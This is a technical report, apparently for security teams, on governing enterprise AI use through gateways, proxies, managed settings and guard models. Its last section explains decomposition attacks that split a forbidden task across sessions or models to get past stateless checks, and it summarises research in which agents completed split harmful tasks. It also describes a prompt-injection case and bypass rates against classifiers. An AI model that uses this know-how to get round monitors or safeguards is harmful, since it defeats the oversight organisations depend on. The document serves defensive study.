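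OpenAI's header is `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id`. It filters out every workspace that isn't on the list, including personal ones. It leaves two gaps that the Claude header doesn't have:

- People can use ChatGPT without logging in, so there is no account to check. OpenAI tells administrators to block addresses that begin with `https://chatgpt.com/backend-anon/` as well.
- OpenAI's instructions apply the header to chatgpt.com only. A program that calls OpenAI's API with a personal key goes to a different address, and the firewall has to stop it.

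*Configure Custom Headers (2026)*, part of Microsoft's Entra documentation, covers such headers for ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub and Google. Cloudflare documents one for Google Workspace, `X-GoogApps-Allowed-Domains`, which takes the organisation's domain instead of an identifier. If a provider has no such setting, the organisation can only block the whole site or tolerate personal accounts.

The proxy must *replace* any copy of the header that arrives from the user's machine. If it only adds its own, ordinary traffic still works and nobody notices the mistake, but a user who supplies a header may get past the restriction. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, written for its government service, describes a test. The administrator temporarily sets the proxy's list to an organisation they don't belong to, then sends a request with a header naming their real organisation. A 403 error means the proxy's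 value took effect, a 400 error means both headers arrived, and a successful response means the user's header took effect.

A request with no header is unrestricted, so the control fails open for any device that isn't behind the proxy.

### Managed settings for coding tools

An organisation can lock the configuration of coding tools. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both read administrator settings that override the developer's.

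An administrator can require Claude Code developers to log in to a particular organisation. Login fails for any other account, according to *Authentication API*, a copy of part of Anthropic's settings reference. If the company runs Anthropic's gateway, the administrator can require login through it. Codex has separate settings to restrict the login method and the ChatGPT workspace. If a developer's credentials don't match these settings, Codex logs them out and exits, according to OpenAI's *Authentication*.

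Whether the settings take effect can depend on how they reach the machine. The provider can deliver them over the internet when the tool starts, or the company can install them through device management. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes internet delivery for Codex as best effort. If the download fails and there is no valid saved copy, Codex runs without those rules. By default, Claude Code also runs without the settings if the download fails on a machine that has never downloaded them. An administrator can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make it exit instead, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*.

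Delivering settings over the internet also works poorly with a gateway. Claude Code may skip the download when someone has set a custom model address, which is how many tools connect to a gateway. The download also comes from api.anthropic.com, which a strict firewall rule would block for laptops. And Claude Code never accepts settings over the internet that force login through Anthropic's gateway. Device management is the better choice for any company that has it. Anthropic's gateway can also deliver settings, except the ones that force login through it.

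The remaining weaknesses are hard to remove. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the installed settings, although device management can restore them on a schedule. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, the settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by calling the API from another program.

### Finding AI software on devices

Device management can restrict which programs and browser extensions people install, and it can report which ones are installed. This works for products with an installer. But a home-made agent may be a few dozen lines of Python, and the inventory shows only that Python is installed.

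Canale and Soulis tested whether software on the laptop could find such agents. They ran 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads five times each on one Windows machine. One approach, based only on behaviour, flagged any program that held an encrypted web connection and also ran commands. It flagged four of the nine harmless workloads. Three were scripts built to act like agents while contacting ordinary services, and the fourth was `npm install`, a command that JavaScript developers use constantly.

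Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the program is communicating with a known AI service. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and found all 12 agents in most runs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the test favored the tool, because each scan took place seconds after the agent started and they had used some of the same cases to correct the tool. When they scanned an intermittently active agent at 40 random moments, the tool found it 15 times. For providers that share IP addresses with unrelated websites, it could identify a connection only while the provider's name was still in the Windows DNS cache, which is five minutes at most, so an hourly scan will usually miss one that stays open.

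The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that used an unknown relay, and one inside WSL 2, the Linux virtual machine that many Windows developers use. Anthropic's *Admin setup* also warns that security software on the Windows side can't see processes inside WSL 2. An organisation that allows WSL 2 needs a separate sensor inside Linux. Continuous logging of processes and network connections would catch short-lived programs better than hourly scans, but Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

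An early version of Agent Detector misidentified ordinary programs as unapproved agents when a developer set the model address for their whole account, as they might to use the company's gateway. Canale and Soulis fixed this by requiring an actual outbound connection.

### Retiring old keys

Teams that called providers directly before the gateway was installed will still have working keys in scripts, build systems and old laptops. An administrator should list every key in each provider account, find out when it was last used, and assign it an owner. The administrator can revoke keys that nobody has used recently first. For each remaining key, the owner moves the application to the gateway and its brokered credentials, and then the administrator revokes the key. The October attack on LiteLLM began with an exposed key that the team had flagged but never revoked, so each key on the list needs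 a deadline for revocation and a test afterwards to confirm that it no longer works.

Restricting network addresses gives some protection in the meantime. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for OpenAI API* describes a setting that rejects API requests from unlisted addresses, even if the key is valid. If the list contains only the gateway and the approved exceptions, a copied key won't work from any other address. The setting covers only the organisation's own account, so it doesn't affect a key that an employee bought privately.

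### Reconciling the bill with the gateway's records

The provider's bill is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the gateway. Suppose a provider bills a company for 46 million tokens in one month, but the gateway recorded 40 million for that provider. The difference is 6 million tokens, or 13% of the bill.

Before looking for a culprit, the administrator checks that both totals cover the same thing. The month has to start and end at the same moment in both systems, and both have to count input, output and cached tokens in the same way. Then the administrator breaks the bill down by key:

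| Key | Billed | Recorded by the gateway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway's own key | 41 million | 40 million | 1 million |
| Automated build system | 3.5 million | 0 | 3.5 million |
| Prototype from last year | 1.5 million | 0 | 1.5 million |

The build system turns out to be an approved exception, but the prototype's key is being used to bypass the gateway. Its owner left the team, and another developer found the key in the code and has been using it since. The provider's usage report gives the times of the calls and the models used, and the firewall log for those times shows which machine made them. The administrator moves the developer to the gateway and revokes the key.

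The 1 million tokens on the gateway's own key need closer investigation. The gateway may have lost some records, as an early version of PayPal's did when callers disconnected, or someone may have copied the key. Usage at times when the gateway recorded no calls would point to a copy, and the administrator should replace the key immediately.

In this example, the confirmed bypass is 1.5 million tokens, about 3% of the bill, and most of the original 13% had an innocent explanation. But a gateway that overcounts by a million tokens will hide a million tokens of direct use. Comparing the counts key by key makes that less likely.

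The company should repeat the exercise for every place where it buys models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell them, and that usage appears on the cloud bill. Subscriptions need a separate check because calls made through them can bypass the gateway without appearing on the API bill. For example, when a developer signs in to Codex with an API key, OpenAI charges the company's API account, but when a developer signs in with ChatGPT, the usage draws on the subscription's credits.

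Usage on personal accounts is missing from both the 46 million and the 40 million, because the provider bills the employee, or nobody if the account is free. The same is true of aggregator accounts that employees pay for, local models, and most AI features inside other software. The two totals could therefore match even if half the staff pasted documents into personal chatbots. Expense claims may reveal a few of the paid accounts.

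### The dispute over bans

Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Blocking a service on managed laptops prevents staff from pasting code into it from those laptops. It also stops people who act without thinking. ITPro's *AI tools are growing in popularity at enterprises* reports that in a Deloitte study, 40% of workers who used unauthorised AI tools said they saw no risk, and about a third doubted that the company could check. A refusal page would show these workers that using the tools is risky and that the company can check.

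Critics say that people will move to devices the company can't monitor, and some do. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"? (2025)* reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose employers had banned AI. Several admitted using it secretly, and three used it on personal laptops while keeping it off company devices. One described having to choose between breaking the rule and working more slowly. The interviewees had unusually strong reasons to want the tools, and a few interviews can't show how many employees in general would do the same. TechRadar's article on the PagerDuty survey, *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, also says that some employees use personal devices to hide their AI use.

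*Governing Bring Your Own AI (2026)* goes further and concludes that prohibition leaves an organisation with nearly as much risk as its baseline approach, while layered controls reduce the risk substantially. That conclusion comes from a mathematical model and depends on the values its authors chose, so it is an argument about what could happen and should not be cited as a measurement of what bans do.

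The usual reply to the critics is that employees have little reason to go elsewhere if the approved service is good. *Chat First, Worry Later (2026)*, a study of ChatGPT use at work, warns that strict limits may push employees towards less vetted tools and recommends policies that teach them about privacy risks. But offering a service isn't enough. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* says that companies are providing AI, but not the AI that workers want. People can also hide how they use AI if they fear the approval process. One of the blind and low-vision professionals used approved models but described the work to their employer only vaguely, worried that more detail would lead to restrictions.

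The evidence supports blocking personal accounts on managed devices, provided the approved service is already available and meets employees' needs. Otherwise, an employee who loses a useful tool in March and gets a replacement in June has three months to get into the habit of using their own phone. The refusal page should link to the approved service. The providers' own error messages don't include this link; the only instruction in Anthropic's is to contact an administrator.

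A company can also look for displacement in its own data. After the block, the proxy log will show fewer visits to personal AI accounts. If the same people start using the approved service more, they have probably switched. If their use of it stays flat, they have either stopped using AI for that work or moved to a device the company can't monitor. The company can't tell which from the logs, but an anonymous survey might help.

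## Inspecting each request and response as it passes

The gateway can read the calls that pass through it, and the builder has to decide when to check them. A check can run on the request before the model receives it, on the answer while the model is generating it, or on the whole exchange afterwards.

### Before, during or after the answer

Only a check before the gateway calls the model can keep a customer's details inside the organisation. This check delays the start of the answer by however long it takes to run. It doesn't cover what the model will write, so an organisation with rules about answers has to check the answers too.

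Answers are hard to check because they arrive in fragments. Suppose a model writes 160 tokens at 40 tokens a second. A gateway that checks only the finished answer must either show the text as it arrives, so the user has read everything before the check runs, or leave the user with an empty screen for four seconds.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the delays for three designs by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short sentences. Each check took 36 milliseconds.

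| When the check runs | Added delay | Text released before a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| After the full answer | 36 ms | All of it, if the gateway streams |
| After each sentence, with the model paused | 576 ms | Only sentences that passed |
| After each sentence, while the model writes the next | 36 ms | Only sentences that passed |

The last design is the best of the three. The gateway holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it while the model continues generating text. At up to 160 tokens a second, the model needs at least 62.5 milliseconds for a sentence, so every check except the final one finishes in time. At 320 tokens a second, the model outpaces the check, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that with a much slower guard, the user would see text at the guard's pace. These figures come from simulations with a fixed time per check,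 and a busy guard on another server would take longer.

Checking partial text also causes mistakes because the guard can't see what comes next, a problem *FreoStream* (2026) tries to fix. The opening of a chemistry lesson can look like the start of harmful instructions. Yu and colleagues counted a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the guard flagged it at any point. On their own test set, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 92% on complete answers by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When it checked the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it flagged 59% of the safe answers. SentGuard, which they had trained on partial answers, caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones, averaged over five test sets. Those sets contain a lot of borderline material, so the rate of wrong flags on office work should be lower. Even so, builders should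 test a guard designed for finished answers on partial text before running it on a stream.

When a check fires partway through an answer, the gateway can mask the offending words, switch to a prepared reply or end the stream. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues recommend closing the connection properly. If the connection breaks instead, the client program may retry the request. A chat user may do no harm with two bad sentences, but an agent will carry out a tool call as soon as it receives one, so the gateway should hold back each tool call until the check on it has finished.

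### Pattern rules, guard models and providers' classifiers

A pattern rule looks for text of a known form, such as a card number, the standard opening of a secret key or a sentence from a published attack. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and is easy to explain to the person it blocks. Card numbers include a check digit, so a rule can discard most random 16-digit numbers. But rules miss anything reworded, and they flag harmless text that looks similar, such as order numbers.

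A *guard model* is a classifier, often itself a language model, that judges whether a request or response breaks a policy. It can recognise a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording, but it requires running a second model. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from an Alibaba research group, reports tests in which adding a large guard model raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times the original. The ratio depends on the size of the protected model, so it would be lower for a company calling a very large one.

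False alarms are the bigger difficulty. *PGuard* compares five separate guard models on two collections of harmless prompts. All five flagged less than 1% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of simple written instructions, but between 5% and 15% of those in WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. YuFeng-XGuard's rate rose from 0.24% to 10.3%. Real people write long, messy prompts about crime novels, medication and server logs, so a vendor's figure from tidy test data is a poor guide to how often a guard will flag them. An organisation should measure the false-alarm rate on a sample of its own traffic before letting a guard block anything.

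Alibaba's own detector reads the internal signals of the model that is writing the answer, so it doesn't need a second large model. It reduced the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by about 2% at most. It uses less computing power but isn't much less prone to false alarms, as it flagged 7% to 10% of the WildChat prompts. It works only on models the organisation hosts. PayPal could in principle use it for the open-weight models it runs itself, some of them on SGLang, the serving software the detector supports.

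Providers can read those signals for their own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal signals during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

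These figures are far better than any of the guard models achieved on WildChat, but the task is narrower because the system checks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has no information about a company's customer list or its rule against ranking job applicants, so the company can't rely on the provider to enforce its own policies.

A gateway can check each answer together with its prompt, because it already has both and doesn't need access to the model. Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and answers separately. Testers got past it by scattering a request through a long prompt, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to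 2 in 226,000, while the checks required 50% more computation. Two is a small number to base a rate on, but the reasoning behind the change is sound.

### Data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention (DLP) means finding sensitive data on its way out and stopping or altering it. Sasidharan and colleagues describe how PayPal does this for applications that handle such data. A support worker might ask a model to draft a reply to a customer in a prompt that includes the customer's name, date of birth and card number.

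Pattern rules find the card number. The date is harder, since it could be a birthday or a delivery date, so a detection model that PayPal trained for the purpose reads the words around it. Both detectors run on PayPal's own systems, before any text goes to an outside provider. The gateway then takes the action that PayPal has chosen for that application:

- **Block.** The gateway refuses the request. This is the safest choice, but the worker gets no draft, and a false alarm stops legitimate work.
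- **Redact.** The gateway masks or deletes the sensitive parts and sends the rest. The model can't use what it doesn't receive. If the reply depends on whether the customer is over 65, a masked date of birth makes the task impossible.
- **Replace.** The gateway swaps each value for a realistic surrogate in the same format, so the model receives an invented name, date and card number. When the answer comes back, the gateway puts the real values in place of the surrogates.

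Replacement suits conversations best, because the text still reads naturally and the provider never receives the values the detectors found. PayPal normally streams answers without waiting for any outside check, but with replacement the gateway has to process the answer before releasing it.

Replacement has weaknesses that a builder should test for. If the gateway substitutes a surrogate date of birth, the model will apply the age rule to the wrong age, unless the gateway chooses a date that gives the same result under the rule. The model may also change a surrogate, for example by quoting only the last four digits of the card, and a simple search for the full number would then miss it. PayPal's gateway keeps the original values for only one request, so if the provider stores the conversation, a later answer could repeat a surrogate from an earlier turn that the gateway can no longer replace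 with the original.

DLP reduces exposure but does not guarantee that nothing leaks, as Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge. Its accuracy varies with the type of data, and they publish no recall figures. Card numbers are probably among the easier types to detect, but a sentence such as "the only surgeon in the village" identifies a person without containing anything a rule could match. PayPal therefore also relies on classifying the data each application may handle and on its contracts with providers. An organisation with data that must never leave its systems should keep that data away from outside models.

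### What the gateway can't read

A call can pass through the gateway while much of what the model receives stays out of view.

Conversation history is the most important case for detecting split tasks. Many applications resend the whole conversation on every turn, but OpenAI can also store it. The application then sends the newest message with a `previous_response_id` or a conversation ID, and OpenAI supplies the earlier messages and tool outputs. The request passing through the gateway might contain only "now do the same for the second file". OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but this limit does not apply to items in a conversation.

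The remedy is to require `store: false` and make the application resend the full history. The gateway can enforce this by refusing requests that contain either kind of ID. If an application needs stored history, the gateway can keep its own copy of each turn or retrieve the stored responses from OpenAI, which adds delay. Missed history also appears in the bill, because OpenAI charges for the earlier messages as input. A one-line request with 20,000 input tokens shows that the gateway missed most of the conversation.

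Setting `store: false` does not keep a long conversation readable to the gateway if the provider uses *compaction*, which shortens earlier turns to save tokens. When OpenAI's servers compact a conversation, they return an encrypted item for the application to send back in place of the old text. OpenAI says this item is not meant for people to interpret, and Vercel, which runs a gateway, tells its customers that they can't read OpenAI's compacted text. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* shows a similar "opaque blob" for Grok. The application can instead write an ordinary summary, and UK AISI's Inspect testing tool supports both methods. The gateway can read an ordinary summary, so a gateway that needs readable history should turn off the provider's compaction.

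Gateways also can't read most of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because providers withhold it. OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning; with `store: false`, it returns an encrypted copy for the application to send back on the next turn. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy, along with a readable summary if `display` is "summarized". Neither company has a setting that gives a gateway the full text, so an organisation that needs it has to host an open-weight model. Summaries are worth requesting and logging, but they can leave out the detail an investigator wants.

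Text checks cannot read live audio. PayPal's gateway forwards each piece of sound as it arrives, because a pause would disrupt a phone call. Sasidharan and colleagues say it records voice sessions in the same access log as other traffic, but they do not describe any inspection of what people say. A gateway can transcribe a copy of the call and check the transcript. It can then end the call, but only after the words have reached the provider. Alternatively, it can turn speech into text before sending it to the model, so that ordinary checks apply, but this delays every turn.

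Files need similar preparation, since the gateway has to extract the text from scans and compressed archives before it can check them. If an application uploads a file in advance and later refers to it by an ID, the gateway should inspect the upload and keep the result with that ID. Pictures are hard to check even when the gateway can open them. In the *PGuard* tests, Llama Guard 4, which accepts images, had an average F1 of only 47% on prompts that combined pictures and text.

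When a model uses a tool, only the model's instruction to use it and whatever the agent includes in its next call to the model pass through the gateway. Errico and colleagues explain that a tool server can run as a program on the user's machine and exchange messages with the agent without using the network. The gateway can still check the tool's result when the agent sends it in the next call. In one of their examples, a customer's support ticket contains instructions for the agent to collect internal logs and upload them elsewhere. A gateway that treats tool results as untrusted text may catch those instructions before the model reads them. To inspect the tool's actions themselves, an organisation has to route tool calls through a gateway as well. PayPal is working on routing tool calls through the same entry point as its models.

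### A million requests a day

Even when a gateway can read everything, rare violations are hard to find. Suppose it handles one million requests a day, ten of them malicious, and its check has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags nine malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

Reviewing the day's flags at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours, or the full working day of about 40 people. Automatically blocking flagged requests instead would interrupt 10,000 honest requests a day. A 1% false-positive rate is also optimistic for a general guard model. Some reached 10% on WildChat, which would mean 100,000 false flags a day.

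The usual answer is a second, more expensive check that examines only what the first one flags. Suppose it costs 50 times as much per request. Running it on all the traffic would multiply the bill by 50, but running it on 10,009 flagged requests adds only about half the cost of the first check. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the result looks excellent:

| | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
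|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second check clears 99% of false flags | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Second check clears 74% of false flags | 8 | 2,600 | 0.3% |

The middle row assumes that the second check is as accurate on flagged requests as on ordinary ones. It probably isn't, because classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same requests. The 74% in the last row comes from a real pair of checks. *PGuard* reports that on harmless Alpaca prompts, Alibaba's detector flagged 0.215% of responses, and a second, slower guard reduced that to 0.056%. The 74% is rough because it is based on only 16 responses, but it is far below 99%.

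It helps if the two checks work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that a detector reading the model's internal signals and a separate classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers were. A gateway without access to those signals could combine a guard model with facts about the caller, such as their job.

The second check can't catch what the first one missed. In the example, overall recall falls from 90% to about 81%. Since the first check escalates requests rather than refusing them, a builder can make it much more sensitive, as Anthropic does by escalating 5.5% of traffic. At Anthropic's final rate of 0.05%, a million requests a day would still produce 500 flags, of which at most ten could be real. Flags like these can justify a closer look at an account, but they are no basis for accusing anyone.

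### What one request can reveal

Single-request checks work best when the evidence is in the text, as with a card number or an openly forbidden request. All five separate guard models in *PGuard* had an F1 above 99% on StrongREJECT, a standard set of openly forbidden requests. They scored between 79% and 94% on a collection of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The prompts in that collection are fixed, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the guard.

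A gateway needs a separate detector for planted instructions. On a set of prompt-injection tests, the same five models scored only 42% to 62%. They mainly detect harmful subjects, and an instruction to forward a file to a new address doesn't mention any. Pattern rules can catch copies of published attacks, and a classifier trained on injections can catch some variations.

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues distinguish attacks that are visible in a single prompt from those that build up over a conversation. Detecting the second kind requires a stateful monitor, which has access to the earlier turns and often uses another model to read them.

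The guard models did worst on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of exam-style questions about knowledge that could help an attacker, their F1 scores were between 7% and 24%. A stricter guard would flag more of these questions, including those from the company's own security staff, who need the answers.

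## How a task split across several models passes these checks

Most of the checks in the previous section are *stateless checks*, which evaluate each request without regard to earlier ones. A split task gets past them because the organisation would want to allow each request in it, taken alone. Research papers call this a decomposition attack.

### A profile in four requests

Suppose a furniture retailer forbids its staff to build profiles of named customers. A salesperson wants one anyway, to guess how much a particular customer can afford. If they uploaded the customer's file and asked for a profile, a guard model that applied the policy would probably block the request. They send four smaller requests to three approved models instead:

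| Request | Model | What the salesperson learns |
|---|---|---|
| Add up a list of order totals by month | A | Spending |
| Name the part of the city that some postcodes cover | B | Home area |
| Find the most common times in a list of delivery slots | C | Daily routine |
| Name the company that uses a certain email domain | A | Employer |

The requests don't include the customer's name or card number, so data-loss prevention has little to detect. They also look like ordinary work. Accountants add up orders and delivery planners group postcodes, so a rule that blocked the salesperson's requests would block theirs too.

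The salesperson then types the four answers into one row of a spreadsheet, next to the customer's name. This completes the profile without using a model. The gateway can apply all its rules correctly, and the salesperson still ends up with a profile that the policy forbids.

### The definition

Call the forbidden task *T*, and let *N* be the set of pieces of information or work that a person needs to complete it. The person sends requests *r₁* to *rₙ*, and the answer to each request *rᵢ* supplies some set of pieces, *P(rᵢ)*. The requests form a split task if four things are true:

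1. The check refuses a direct request for *T*.
2. The check allows each *rᵢ* on its own.
3. No single *P(rᵢ)* contains all of *N*.
4. *P(r₁)* to *P(rₙ)* together contain all of *N*.

In the retailer's case, *N* is spending, home area, daily routine and employer, and each answer supplies one of them.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar but stricter definition. It requires that a stateless classifier *should* allow each request, which excludes requests that get through only because the classifier is poor. It also requires that the attacker's own model can't complete the task without the protected service. Researchers need the second condition to measure how much the service contributed, but a company enforcing a policy doesn't, because the profile would break the rules even if the salesperson had worked out all four facts by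 hand.

In a split task, unlike a jailbreak, every model can behave as its developer intended. Real attempts often don't fit this definition neatly, and in several of the experiments below the models refused some of the pieces.

### Turns, sessions, models and accounts

People can spread the requests in four ways, which they can also combine.

| Split across | What a provider receives | What the gateway receives |
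|---|---|---|
| Turns of one conversation | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, if the application resends its history |
| Separate sessions | Every session, but none contains the text of the others | The same, under one staff login |
| Models from different providers | Only the requests to its own models | All requests to approved models |
| Accounts | Requests that seem to come from different customers | Requests under different logins, and nothing sent from private accounts |

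The salesperson's four requests are split across sessions and models. If the three models belong to three providers, one provider receives two of the requests and the others receive one each. Only the gateway receives all four, which is its main advantage over a provider, but it has to compare them to benefit. A gateway that runs a stateless check on each request will pass all four, even though they are next to one another in its log.

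The gateway also loses this advantage if one of the models runs on the person's own laptop. It then receives only the requests to the approved model, and a split across two models looks like one employee asking one model a few technical questions. This matters for the experiments below because anyone could download the weaker model in each two-model test on text or code.

### What a second model adds

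Some tasks have a part that can't be made innocent by rewording. A user can send that part to a permissive model and the rest to a stronger, stricter one. If the customer's delivery times were buried in thousands of untidy notes from drivers, the salesperson might need a strong model to extract them. Writing the forbidden profile from the four facts takes very little skill, so a small permissive model could then do it.

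*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured this effect with models that are now several generations old. The task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. There were 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. The strong model did the ordinary programming, and the weak model did the part that the strong one would refuse. As a control, each model also attempted both parts alone.

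| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, doing both parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored zero whether or not the task was split. Splitting the task made Mistral and Mixtral do worse and hardly helped Llama 2 70B until it was combined with a second model. So the improvement came from combining models, not from splitting alone.

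The pair that Jones and colleagues highlight, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus, had the largest gain in the coding test, from about 3% to about 43%. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the cases alone and gained only six percentage points. Llama 2 13B gained almost nothing, presumably because it was too weak to do even its own part reliably.

A language model wrote the questions, and GPT-4 graded the programs. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses, and say that some of them struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. A separate test with image generators, in which the forbidden content was nudity, gave firmer evidence because the researchers graded the pictures themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. For scenes in unrealistic settings, the combination succeeded 30% of the time and neither generator alone exceeded 2%, so errors by GPT-4 can't explain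 the whole effect.

### The right baseline

A more recent test shows how much the result depends on the comparison. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) introduced the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), designed to contain questions that a strong model would refuse and a weak one would get wrong. They had a model write several thousand biology questions and kept the roughly 1% for which strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused, and weak models usually answered incorrectly. BSD has 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and a smaller set on cybersecurity.

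GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. They then had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, break each question into smaller ones, send those to GPT-5 and use the replies to choose a final answer. The best version of this method scored 50.6%.

The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused nearly every question, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The example questions that Brown and colleagues print have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. They describe Qwen's own score as near random. When Qwen did every step itself, including answering the smaller questions, it scored between about 28% and 33%. Access to GPT-5 therefore added around 20 percentage points to what the attacker could already do. Even that may slightly overstate the gain, since the researchers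 chose the questions partly because Qwen got them wrong.

The same study contains evidence that splitting has costs:

- **Refused pieces.** GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions. About half of the pieces were evidently not innocent enough, and each refusal is something a gateway could record.
- **Lost accuracy.** On an older set of questions that the strong model would answer directly, splitting lowered the score. It is useful only against a model that refuses.
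- **Little gain for a well-equipped attacker.** Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73% by itself and 73% with GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78%.

The last result suggests that splitting tasks this way will matter less for general knowledge as downloadable models improve, because an attacker with a strong unrestricted model doesn't need to use a gateway. It will still matter where the approved models are much better than downloadable ones, or can use tools and data that a local model can't.

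Splitting wasn't the best attack on every model. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 82.0%, while the best ordinary jailbreaks scored 88.7%. Splitting had its largest advantage against GPT-5, where no jailbreak exceeded 18.7%. Stricter safeguards seem to make splitting more attractive by blocking easier attacks.

### Current models

In the tests by Jones and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues, the weak model planned all its questions in advance. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft let the weak model adapt its questions as it worked. They gave a local model, with its refusals removed, a complete hacking task and let it consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 whenever it got stuck. Each consultation started a fresh session, so the strong model received neither the whole task nor its own earlier answers.

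To isolate the effect of the consultations, the researchers counted only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused under a policy they had added, and that the local model had failed three times with the same supporting software but no other model to consult. The tasks came from CyBench, a set of security puzzles with one correct answer each, and BountyBench, which requires a working attack on a known flaw in real software. Programs checked whether each answer was correct or each attack worked, so the results don't depend on a model's opinion.

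| Local model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The numbers are small, and the totals differ because each local model had failed different tasks. Some successes may have been luck on another attempt. Still, the local model clearly matters a great deal. It has to identify what it is missing, request only that, and fit the reply into a longer piece of work. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of 43 BountyBench tasks alone, yet only Gemma gained much from consultation. For someone approving models as a set, a permissive model's skill at organising work therefore deserves as much attention as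 how readily it breaks rules.

The strong models' refusals in these tests were partly artificial. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when the researchers asked directly, with OpenAI's normal safeguards in place, and refused them only under the stricter policy that the researchers wrote into the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that splitting a task defeats the provider's own safeguards. Its setup does resemble that of a company that adds its own use policy to a model's instructions. Russinovich and colleagues repeated their policy before and after every split request, but the strong models still supplied useful pieces because the pieces didn't conflict with it.

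A second test used planning questions about biological weapons, with a model scoring the answers out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone and 83.1 when it could consult a strong model. But it reached 75.3 with the supporting software and no consultation, so more than half of the improvement came from better organisation and information about the scoring. The judge, Grok-4.3, was also one of the two models Gemma consulted. This test is weaker evidence than the hacking results.

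### When one model is enough

Using a second model helps a person evade the checks when part of the task is still recognizably forbidden after the split. If the person can make every part look innocent, one capable model can do them all if it receives them separately.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using agents in a simulated company with a code repository, a database, file storage and staff chat. Their test, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, so it is closer to an insider's behaviour than the tests on biology or hacking are. Another model split each task into steps, six on average. The agent carried out the steps one at a time, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each, so the steps were connected only by the changes it had made to the company's systems.

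Six of the seven agents refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split into pieces, the same six refused a step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. Their attack success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The rate for the seventh agent, a smaller coding model that refused whole tasks less often, rose from 15.7% to 32.0%. About three-quarters of the grading used fixed rules to check the state of the simulated systems, for example whether a database row had changed.

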